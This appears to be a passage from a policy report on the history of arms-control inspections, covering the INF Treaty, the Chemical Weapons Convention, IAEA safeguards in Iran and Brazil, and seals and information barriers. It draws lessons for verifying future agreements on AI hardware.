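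Blix also recruited more widely. According to a report in the Mail & Guardian, his team had 270 people from 44 countries, about three times as many countries as UNSCOM's. Only a quarter had worked for UNSCOM. The team included 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. Anyone caught spying faced immediate dismissal.

These rules would have prevented some of what went wrong at UNSCOM. Inspectors on a UN salary have less reason to please their home government, and a ban on sending intelligence out would have ruled out letting the NSA keep whatever UNSCOM didn't need. But a staffing rule would not have exposed a hidden antenna, and a UN contract does not change an inspector's loyalties. By his own account, Ritter was a permanent UN employee when he proposed the eavesdropping, and Englund had pushed for that appointment to protect him from the CIA.

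The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that the one-way rule would weaken inspections. When UNSCOM's inspectors found a machine that could make either weapons or civilian goods, they routinely asked the country that had supplied it for more information. AI inspectors who found an unregistered chip would want to ask its manufacturer, but the manufacturer's government would learn something about the host from the question alone. A workable rule might let inspectors ask about a serial number but forbid them to mention where the chip was or what it was doing.

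UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion. That was too short to show whether its rules could keep out a determined intelligence service.

### Iran's veto

Unlike Iraq, Iran accepted the IAEA's inspectors under an ordinary safeguards agreement, which let it refuse them individually. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors at once, including experts in uranium enrichment. They were about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran said it was responding to political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

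The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged that the agreement allowed Iran to exclude experienced inspectors, but he called the move disproportionate and unprecedented and said that it seriously harmed the agency's work. He could propose replacements, but newcomers would miss changes that someone who had spent years in the same enrichment halls would notice. Iran had therefore weakened the inspections without formally refusing any.

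On 12 June 2025, the agency's board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext, and some accused it of passing them information. Grossi replied that nobody could seriously believe an agency report had caused the war, and that the report contained little new information. By early July, Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation, and the inspectors had left.

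No public evidence shows that inspectors gave Israel or the United States secret information for the attacks. But Iran could have reason to worry even if every inspector was honest, because the agency regularly reports on Iran's uranium and equipment to its member states, which include the United States and Israel. Careful vetting of inspectors cannot prevent an adversary from using reports it is entitled to read. An inspected state can also spy on the agency. Shortly before the war, the agency complained that Iran had collected and analysed its confidential documents.

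An agreement to restart inspections in September 2025 had collapsed by November. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more attacks on nuclear facilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that on 13 November the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back into its key sites. The Austrian outlet News.at reported in *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026) that Iran had told the agency that talks on resuming inspections were impossible in the current security situation.

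The IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran's stated reasons for barring inspectors from other sites included an American offer of a reward for information about its nuclear programme. Such an offer gives the host reason to suspect that any technician who talks to an inspector might be selling information, whatever the inspector's intentions.

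On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Grossi had told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

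Iran's nuclear sites have twice come under attack, so it has good reason to guard information about what survived. But it would give the same reason if it wanted to hide enriched uranium. Inspectors could help tell which explanation is right, but Iran is keeping them out.

### A veto that protects without blocking

The United States and China would each send inspectors as well as receive them, so either could answer an unreasonable refusal by rejecting some of the other's inspectors. The IAEA could not do this to Iran, which sent no inspectors. The threat of retaliation would do less to discourage unreasonable refusals if one country cared much less than the other about inspecting, or if it wanted the agreement to fail.

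The rules can also limit abuse. An agreement could let a host refuse a fixed number of people a year without giving reasons, and require evidence for further refusals. It could adopt START's stricter treatment of people who stay for months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on removing inspectors after notice of a visit. The inspecting party could also propose more people than it needs.

Listing more inspectors than needed would help least with the rarest skills. Suppose an inspecting party lists 60 people and needs 40, but only six of the 60 can judge whether training code does what the host claims. The list can absorb 20 refusals, but the host could refuse just those six and leave nobody able to check the code. The limit on refusals would therefore have to apply to each specialty separately. The host would object to that rule because the people best able to check its code would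 also be the most able to remember it.

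## How did hosts limit what inspectors saw?

A host that admits an inspector can still control most of what that person sees. It can choose the route to the site, keep some doors shut and cover objects in the rooms it opens. A host hiding a violation would do the same, so every protective measure leaves the inspector with some doubt.

### One inspection from notice to departure

The United States told the Soviet Union 16 hours ahead when its first inspection team under the INF Treaty would reach Moscow. It also sent the members' names and the hour at which the team's leader would name a site, but not the site itself. Soviet escorts under Colonel Ivan Abrosimov met the team at the airport on 1 July 1988. After the four-hour wait that the treaty required, the leader, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, named Rechitsa, a base for SS-20 missiles in what is now Belarus.

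Harahan recounts that the Soviet side then had nine hours to get the Americans to the base. It took them there by plane and then by bus. Under the inspection protocol of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, it also had one hour to stop any missile, launcher or related equipment from leaving the site. The base commander briefed the team for about an hour, using a diagram that marked every item the treaty covered. The Soviet Union had declared six missiles and six launchers there when it signed the treaty. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m., and Kelley used only about eight of his 24 hours. He and Abrosimov signed a report in English and Russian, and the team returned to Moscow the same day.

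Inspectors could cover the whole base, but could look inside only buildings, containers and vehicles big enough to hold a banned item. They could examine and measure anything smaller only from the outside. If escorts could show from a doorway that a large room held no missile, the inspectors had to stop there.

The missiles stayed closed. Inspectors measured the outside with tapes and compared the results with standard figures. One specialist team from each side had checked those figures that summer by measuring missiles chosen at random, so the ordinary teams did not need to look more closely.

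Inspectors brought an instant camera, but only an escort could use it. If the inspectors still had doubts about something, they could ask the escort to photograph it. Each side got a print, so the host knew which images had left the base. The photograph went into the report, and the two governments could argue about it later in a joint commission. If the host kept a door shut, inspectors couldn't force it open, but they could make sure both governments knew about it.

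Under the protocol, inspectors needed permission from "the inspecting Party", their own government, to disclose what they had learned. The rule therefore did not limit their debriefings after each trip.

In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the official history chapter on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Americans had trained twenty teams of up to ten inspectors. By mid-March, the US inspection agency had also picked 50 escorts for the Soviet inspectors, spread across three field offices.

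The treaty also allowed each side 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over thirteen years. Such a cap limits how often a rival can observe a base's routines, but once the year's visits are used up, the host knows that no more will come until the next year.

These rules hid files, radios, small workshops and the inside of every missile. They left little doubt about whether a declared base held extra missiles, because an SS-20 was 14 metres long even without its front section. The serious doubt was about undeclared sites. That autumn Lajoie, who went to Rechitsa with Kelley's team, said the treaty limited when and where inspectors could go. Each side had to rely on satellites and spies to monitor undeclared sites.

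### Watching the gate

Occasional visits were not enough to monitor the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty permitted. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the Americans had to be sure that no SS-20 was leaving inside a slightly larger SS-25. The first stages looked alike, and the second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Inspectors inside the assembly hall could have told the missiles apart, but they would also have seen how the Soviet Union built one of its most modern missiles.

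The treaty kept the resident American inspectors, up to 30 of them, outside the factory. Every vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave through one gate with one road and one railway line, and sensors could monitor the two other permitted exits. The Americans watched the gate day and night and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter.

Soviet officials had to declare each large shipment before it reached the gate. American inspectors could then weigh, measure and X-ray it, though the X-ray machine later caused a dispute. Eight times a year, they could have the end of a canister opened and look at the missile without removing it. Because the inspectors chose which canisters to open, anyone smuggling out an SS-20 would have risked discovery each time.

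In May 1988 the Americans agreed not to inspect any shipment smaller than a missile canister. A bare SS-20 was smaller than the canister it normally travelled in, so it could have left the factory uninspected. The Soviet side therefore promised that nothing between those two sizes would leave.

At Magna, Utah, Soviet inspectors watched a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. The plant was still making other motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. Its owner put a nine-foot double fence around the 185-acre site. The inspectors observed all departing traffic, but they could examine a load only if it was at least as big as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They checked the size with a tape and a measuring rod. Their hosts also barred them from visiting private homes, though they could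 accept invitations to speak to local clubs.

Checking what leaves a factory reveals less than going inside, because the finished product gives away few of its secrets. A missile in a canister shows very little about how workers cast the fuel, how many parts fail inspection or what the engineers are designing next. But the inspectors at Votkinsk still learned more than whether the factory was complying. Their monthly reports recorded how many vehicles had left carrying a missile at least as large as an SS-20, which gave the United States a regular count of the factory's output of permitted missiles.

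The main remaining doubt was whether the Soviet Union was making SS-20s somewhere else. It could have built a second assembly line or sent parts out of Votkinsk in small lorries. Either would have been much more trouble than hiding banned missiles among permitted ones, so the gate check ruled out the easiest way to cheat. The check worked because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed, but a stolen computer file could get past it.

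The treaty provided a way to show missiles already in service without admitting anyone. During the first three years, the United States could request a display at an SS-25 base up to six times a year. Soviet crews then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring out the missiles and launchers so that satellites could photograph them. This revealed nothing else inside the base, but satellite images could not show what was in a canister.

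### Preparing for visitors

Before the first Soviet inspectors arrived, American officials held mock inspections at all 31 American sites covered by the INF Treaty, starting at Greenham Common in England on 7 April 1988. The mock inspectors spoke Russian, followed the treaty's procedures, and usually inspected each site twice. Robert Yablonski, an Air Force officer who led escort teams, thought it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union also held rehearsals.

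A host can rehearse an inspection to learn what visitors will see from a corridor and whether staff can clear a building in the time available. The rehearsal itself hides nothing, and it leaves no doubt about compliance as long as the host uses it to protect secrets and not to practise hiding violations. But an inspector who finds a well-prepared site can't tell which purpose the rehearsal served.

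Escorts also decided how inspectors travelled. Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard officer who interpreted on 34 inspections in the Soviet Union, remembered long waits in airports with no control over when her team would leave. By choosing the road or flight path, a host can keep visitors away from unrelated sites. The inspecting party loses very little if the team arrives on time and can confirm that it is in the right place. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore gives inspectors the right to use location-finding equipment.

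Some hosts could also cover objects. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), part of the British law implementing the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, includes a right to shroud objects and restricts photography of "sensitive points". A cover works best when it conceals the object's shape and the host has also covered several ordinary objects. If only one of twenty machines in a hall is covered, inspectors learn which one their intelligence services should investigate. Covering all twenty avoids this but leaves very little to inspect.

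Private companies needed help with such decisions because few had dealt with foreign inspectors. In the early 1990s the US Department of Defense set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program to advise government sites and defence contractors. Its specialists helped companies work out what an inspector could learn at a site, choose protective measures and train their staff. The aim was to protect secrets while still giving inspectors the access the treaty required. Without such advice, a contractor might cover too little and reveal a secret, or cover so much that it appeared to be violating the treaty.

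### Managed access to a suspected chemical site

Even an aircraft factory could have needed this advice under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because any member can request a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, declared or not, that it suspects of a violation, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The negotiators could not use size to limit where inspectors looked, as they had with missiles, because a cupboard can hold a dangerous amount of nerve agent.

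The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access, under which the host must let inspectors in but negotiates with them over what they see. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the full rules.

#### The perimeter and the timetable

The state requesting the inspection draws a perimeter around the suspected site. The perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole original area. The host can therefore keep inspectors further away during negotiations, but it can't exclude the building they came to see.

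The host has 36 hours after the team lands to bring it to the site. If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's version stands. The host must therefore provide access within 108 hours of the team's landing. Declared chemical facilities have a shorter timetable.

| | Missile base under the INF Treaty | Undeclared site under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
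|---|---|---|
| When the host learns the location | After the team arrives in the country | At least 12 hours before it arrives |
| When the host must let the team in | About 10 hours after learning the location | Up to 108 hours after the team arrives |
| First control on what leaves | A ban on moving treaty items, within an hour of learning the location | A record of departing vehicles, within 12 hours of the team's arrival |
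| Length of the inspection | 24 hours, or up to 32 by agreement | 84 hours, or longer by agreement |

With the minimum notice, a host can have five days to prepare before inspectors get inside. For the first 24 hours, it does not have to record which vehicles leave. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars.

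This delay is less damaging than it looks because chemicals are hard to remove completely. Inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter while they wait, and traces of a nerve agent can remain in drains and pipes after the host has taken away the containers. The delay would matter much more if the evidence were a document or computer file that someone could destroy.

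#### What the host may hide

Before inspectors enter a building, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a particular area. Fewer people can then memorize what is there, but the rest of the team has to rely on one colleague's judgement.

The host may also limit what inspectors learn from a sample. A full analysis of a sample from a pipe could reveal a company's manufacturing process, so the host can insist that the analysis show only whether the sample contains chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products.

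Restricting tests to listed chemicals protects trade secrets very well, but it would miss a weapon that isn't on the lists. Novichok nerve agents were not listed until 2020, two years after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. Before then, a host could have made a Novichok and passed such a test, unless production left traces of a listed chemical.

Hosts can also let inspectors choose a set number of rooms and keep the rest closed. Suppose a building has 20 rooms and inspectors may choose five. If banned work is going on in one room, they have a 25 percent chance of picking it. If it is spread over three rooms, the chance of picking at least one of them rises to 60 percent. The host keeps three-quarters of the building private, but a small violation would probably go undetected. This method is much better at detecting production that needs a lot of space than work at a single laboratory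 bench.

#### What the host owes in return

A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way, such as lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may restrict access to protect national security or to take account of constitutional limits on searches, but it may not use either reason to hide a violation. The constitutional limits were important to the United States because a company there might insist on a warrant.

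The convention doesn't define how much alternative evidence is enough. Inspectors who are still unsatisfied can say so in their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The host sees a draft and can ask the Technical Secretariat, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat decides whether to agree.

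The inspection team may not include citizens of the accusing state or the accused state, but the accusing state can send an observer. The observer can make recommendations to the inspectors and stay in contact with the accusing state's embassy. The host decides how much of the site the observer sees.

Managed access works well when the secret is separate from the suspected violation. A host can cover a radar and still let inspectors test the floor beneath it for nerve agent. Managed access works badly when the two are the same, for example when inspectors want to examine the process the company most wants to protect. Covering the equipment then hides what the inspectors need to see, and the host may have no other convincing evidence to offer.

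### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

The convention came into force in 1997, and no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since, partly because states have had gentler options. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has dealt successfully with a range of compliance problems through means such as informal clarification and technical assistance. Many of these problems probably did not call for a public accusation. In Syria, where the allegations were far more serious, the organisation used special fact-finding missions instead of challenge inspections.

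A request also carries risks for the state that makes it. That state has to explain its suspicion and support it with appropriate information, which could reveal its spying methods to the accused state. The accused state might respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused state had used its five days to hide evidence, it could present the result as proof of innocence. The convention's governing council can also stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote if it considers the request frivolous or abusive.

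A state with strong secret evidence may prefer not to reveal it, and a state with weak evidence has good reason not to risk embarrassment. Both explanations are plausible, but governments rarely discuss requests they decided not to make.

The right to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, though less so the longer it goes unused. The OPCW has practised challenge inspections with cooperative hosts, but nobody has yet seen how the rules would work against a government that was hiding chemical weapons.

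### Two hours' notice at a centrifuge plant

In uranium enrichment plants, the machines that owners wanted to keep secret were also the ones that could be used for a violation. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to increase the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. Operators connect many centrifuges in chains called cascades. Most power stations need uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while bombs generally need about 90 percent. An operator could get from one level to the other by rearranging the pipes between the centrifuges.

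Inspectors wanted to enter the cascade halls because that was where an operator would make weapons-grade uranium. The companies objected because their centrifuge design was valuable to competitors, and governments worried that it would help another country build a bomb. Excluding inspectors would have protected the design completely, but it would also have prevented them from checking the halls.

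From 1980 to 1983 the countries with this technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The countries were Australia, Japan, the United States and the three partners in the European company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). Inspectors would do most of their work outside the halls, where they could measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant. They could also ask to enter a hall without warning four to twelve times a year, depending on the plant's size, and the operator had to admit them within two hours.

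The time limit on admitting inspectors gave staff long enough to put away spare parts and cover sensitive equipment, but much too little time to reconnect a cascade that had been making weapons-grade uranium and remove the evidence. This greatly reduced the need for close inspection. Inside the hall, inspectors looked mainly for changes in the pipework and could take some measurements, but they had no right to examine the inside of a centrifuge.

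The compromise left some doubt about what happened between visits. An operator who had just been inspected might gamble that the next inspection was weeks away, although unpredictable timing made this risky. From the mid-1990s, inspectors reduced the doubt by wiping surfaces and testing the dust for particles of highly enriched uranium. These particles can remain long after an operator has restored the original pipework, so inspectors could learn more about a plant's past without seeing more of its machines.

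The participants had an unusual reason to balance secrecy against effective inspection, because each had secrets to protect from the others but also wanted inspections strong enough to stop other countries from using centrifuges to make bombs. Their governments were friendly, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what two rivals would accept.

### Brazil's screens

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges that its navy had developed. It put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them. Brazilian officials said that the design was more efficient than foreign ones and that they had to protect it from industrial spying.

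Some outsiders suspected that the panels hid a design Brazil had obtained abroad. They had good reason to ask, because the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had confessed earlier that year to selling centrifuge technology to other countries. But no public evidence showed that Brazil had bought from Khan, and a state with an original design would have had just as much reason to use panels.

The two sides reached a settlement later in 2004. Brazil kept the centrifuges hidden but let inspectors see more of the pipes, valves and connections around them. The plant began operating in 2006.

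This was a reasonable compromise for the IAEA's main purpose. Inspectors needed to know whether the plant was making more highly enriched uranium than Brazil had declared, or diverting any material, and the pipes and uranium flows were more useful for this than the shape of a rotor. The panels made it harder to judge how much uranium each machine could enrich, and so how quickly Brazil could make material for a bomb if it ever decided to. They also left the design's origin unclear, which mattered to anyone investigating the black market, but inspectors didn't need to know it to account for Brazil's uranium.

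The settlement could not show whether Brazil had a second, secret plant. Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader rights to look for undeclared activities. But Brazil had a good record of cooperation by then, and its constitution limits nuclear activities to peaceful purposes. Critics worried more about Iran, which was arguing with the agency over its own centrifuges and could ask for the same screens. The IAEA had learned only recently that Iran had hidden enrichment work for years, so a screen there would have left much more doubt than one at Resende.

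## How were measuring instruments made safe for both sides?

Panels like Brazil's can stop an inspector from seeing a machine, but radiation passes through many covers. Instruments that measure it can answer questions the inspector can't settle by looking, but they can also collect the secrets the cover was meant to hide. The host fears that a device contains a hidden recorder or transmitter, while the inspecting party fears that the host has rigged it to give a reassuring reading. Each side wants to keep the device until it is used, because whoever handles it last could alter it.

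Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, distinguish certification from authentication. Certification is the host's check, before it agrees to use an inspection system, that the system won't give away secrets. Authentication is the inspecting party's check, at the start of every inspection, that the instrument works as designed and its readings are genuine. Even a device that both sides designed together needs authentication, because the host will probably store it between visits.

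Certification and authentication can undermine each other. To certify a radiation detector, the host would like it to have no memory or sockets and never to leave the site, since a device that has been near a secret may have recorded it. These restrictions make it easier to hide a rigged part from the inspecting party. To authenticate the detector, the inspecting party would like to look at its raw data, plug in test equipment, and later take it home to cut it open, all of which give secrets more ways to leak.

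### A neutron count and a disputed X-ray

During the INF talks, the Soviet Union said it planned to base its permitted SS-25 missiles at some former SS-20 sites. American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hold a banned SS-20. Inspectors could distinguish the two from outside with a neutron detector, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the two sides agreed on every step of the measurement. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them on the spot. At later inspections the team measured only the outside of each canister, while the escorts watched and recorded the same data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister.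 After the measurements, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

A 50 percent margin allowed for small differences between warheads but would still catch an SS-20. If the SS-25 benchmark was 100 counts, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass, while an SS-20's three warheads would give about 300. Packing neutron-absorbing material around those warheads could have lowered the count, so the random opening was a valuable second check. The Americans could see the detector's data, so they learned roughly how strongly an SS-25 emitted neutrons. The Soviet Union presumably accepted this because a count taken through a canister wall reveals very little about how a warhead is built.

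The American inspectors had 28 television cameras at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory, while the Soviet inspectors in Utah had four, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). To measure vehicles, the Americans used an infrared scanner connected to a computer. The Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes, which a host can certify by looking at it.

An X-ray machine is much harder to certify. The American CargoScan system measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the missile was inside its railcar. The two governments signed a memorandum on its requirements and installation in December 1989, and American experts declared it ready the next month. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the way it stored data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety arrangements. The objection to the tapes is understandable, because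 an image sharp enough to measure one stage might also show other parts of a modern, treaty-permitted missile, and analysts could study a recording for years.

The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorized the system. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to let it through the scanner. Both sides agreed to leave it in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets took it away. Peterson had it photographed and used a separate treaty right to have the canister opened. Two more missiles left that day without being scanned.

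Lifflander (2015) calls this "Votkinsk missile crisis" a rare low point in the treaty's implementation. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the factory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the changes the experts agreed on met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the memorandum allowed the machine to do. CargoScan was working by the end of March, 27 months after the two leaders signed the treaty.

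In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) urges states to develop secure ways of inspecting AI hardware before an agreement depends on them. The delay at Votkinsk supports this advice. It could have done more damage if the agreement had relied on a single instrument, but the Americans could still measure railcars by hand and have some canisters opened.

### Two sets of equipment for one explosion

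The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It did not take effect until December 1990, largely because the United States doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. A new protocol let each country measure the other's larger tests from close by, using a cable lowered into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was.

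The cable could also pick up electrical signals from the first instants of the explosion, and their shape and timing might reveal how the bomb worked. The protocol therefore provided for "anti-intrusiveness devices", which kept these early signals from reaching the recorder but let through the later ones that the visitors needed. The devices could separate the two kinds of signal because they arrived at different times. A filter is much harder to design when sensitive and needed information arrive together.

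The host also had to worry about the recorder itself. Under the protocol, the visitors brought two identical sets of equipment. The host chose which set the visitors would use and could examine the other.

Each country tried the cable method at the other's test site in 1988. The finished rules were needed only briefly, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and the United States its last in September 1992. As a result, the rules were never exposed to years of attempts to defeat them.

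### How much a random choice is worth

Suppose the inspecting party has hidden a transmitter in one of two otherwise identical recorders. The host dismantles one at random and installs the other. It has a 50% chance of finding the transmitter; otherwise, it installs the altered recorder near its own secrets. If the inspecting party has altered both recorders, the host is certain to dismantle an altered one.

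More generally, suppose the inspecting party delivers *N* devices, of which *m* are altered, and the host dismantles *k* of them. The chance that it catches at least one altered device is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If only one device is altered, the formula reduces to *k*/*N*, the share of devices that the host dismantles.

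| Devices delivered | Altered | Dismantled | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 40% |

Dismantling a random sample of devices works well against a cheat who has to alter many of them, but poorly against one who needs to alter only one. To have an even chance of finding a single altered device, the host must dismantle half of the devices it receives. That is affordable for a few recorders at a test site but very expensive for thousands of sensors in a data centre. Repeating the check over several deliveries helps. If devices arrive in pairs and the host dismantles one of each pair at random, a cheat who alters one device in every pair has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five deliveries.

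These figures assume that an expert who dismantles an altered device always notices the alteration. If the expert notices only 20 percent of the time, the inspecting party can alter both devices in a pair, be sure that the host installs an altered one, and face only a 20 percent risk of discovery. Random choice therefore gives the host little protection unless its experts can reliably recognize a tampered chip.

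The same method can protect the inspecting party. If the host builds the instruments, the inspecting party can choose which one to use and take another home to dismantle. It usually can't take home the one it used, because the host will fear that the device has recorded something. Whichever side builds the instruments, the choice gives no assurance if either side is alone with the chosen device between the choice and the measurement.

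### Seals and cameras

When nobody can watch a device all the time, a seal can show whether someone has opened it. IAEA inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material and on their own equipment. The agency's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Each cap has a unique pattern of marks inside, which the agency photographs beforehand. An inspector later cuts off the seal and sends it to headquarters in Vienna, where technicians compare the marks with the photograph. A newer type uses a cable of optical fibres. As the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone through the rest makes a pattern that is very hard to copy and that inspectors can check on site.

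Seals leave evidence of entry but don't prevent it, and someone has to examine them carefully to find that evidence. Roger Johnston, who led a team of seal testers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, reported that the team had found ways to defeat all of the more than 200 types it studied, mostly within minutes and with simple tools. The testers could practise on spare seals without time pressure, which a host might find harder. But a state has much more time and money than Johnston's team did, so a seal is most useful alongside an independent check, such as a camera pointing at the same door.

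The IAEA's surveillance cameras sit in sealed housings that would reveal tampering, and they digitally sign their images, so a substituted or edited picture fails a later check. These features authenticate the pictures, but they don't show the host that the camera is harmless.

In June 2021, saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj, Iran, that made centrifuge parts, and destroyed one of the four cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had there. Iran removed all four and said it was investigating whether the attackers had used them. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, rejected the idea. In December the two sides agreed that the IAEA would give Iranian security officials a sample camera and technical information to examine, with inspectors present, and would then install new cameras.

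The sample camera could show Iran how the agency's cameras worked, but it was weak evidence about the particular cameras installed. To get stronger evidence, Iran would have needed to choose the sample at random from the batch that the agency was about to install. The agency had complaints too, since the storage unit of the destroyed camera was missing and Iran could not account for it. Iran was also keeping the recordings from other cameras until the 2015 nuclear deal was restored, so the agency could not see them even if it trusted its equipment.

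### Sensors on aircraft

The Treaty on Open Skies, in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it. It protected hosts by limiting the sensors. The sharpest permitted cameras could distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart, which is enough to identify a tank but not to study its fittings. Every sensor also had to be a type that any member could buy.

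Specialists from the member states certified the aircraft and its sensors together. They examined them on the ground, then had the aircraft fly over test targets to find the lowest height at which each camera stayed within the limit. The host could inspect the aircraft again before a mission and put its own people on board. It could also insist that the visitors use an aircraft it supplied. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures, so a host knew which pictures its rivals had.

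These rules worked fairly smoothly while the cameras used film. In 2016 Russia asked to fly digital cameras over the United States. Vincent Stewart, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that digital processing would help Russia learn much more about American bases, ports and infrastructure. Supporters of the treaty answered that the 30-centimetre limit also applied to digital cameras and that commercial satellites already produced similar images.

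The supporters had a good case about any single picture. Stewart worried more about what analysts could do with a large collection of pictures that software could sharpen, compare and search, and the certification tests did not measure that. In September 2018 the United States declined to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital sensors, but reversed that decision within weeks. The United States left the treaty in 2020, mainly over other complaints about Russian compliance, and Russia left the following year.

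### Information barriers

Baker notes that on-site inspections under American and Soviet or Russian arms treaties have mostly involved simple measurements. Missiles, submarines and bombers are large enough to count. Glaser and colleagues expected future agreements to cover the warheads themselves, including those in storage or waiting for dismantling. An inspector would then have to confirm that a closed container held a real warhead, but the measurements that could do this would also reveal the warhead's design.

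One answer is an information barrier, a set of hardware and procedures that takes the sensitive measurement but shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. It can compare the object with a list of attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or with a template, which is a detailed measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. According to Glaser and colleagues, the main difficulty with attributes is agreeing on meaningful ones. Designers had still preferred attributes to templates, partly because attributes can avoid the use of classified items in an inspection. Attributes are also easier to fake, because a host that knows the thresholds knows exactly how to cheat. If the minimum is two kilograms and a real warhead contains four, the host can remove almost half the plutonium and still get a green light.

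From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a measuring system in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, without its inspectors learning how either country built bombs. Their method checked for the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and a mixture of isotopes typical of weapons. Gamma-ray and neutron detectors took the measurements inside a closed system, a computer compared the readings with the thresholds, and lights showed the results. If someone opened the system during a measurement, a safety circuit would cut the power.

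The three parties also drafted a model agreement, but neither country brought one into force. Russian scientists later built a working version of the instrument and demonstrated it to American specialists in 2009 at Sarov, a closed nuclear city. It could show that a container held at least two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead. Authentication also remained difficult, because a rigged machine could pass an inspecting party's tests with known samples and still show a green light whenever the host gave it a hidden signal.

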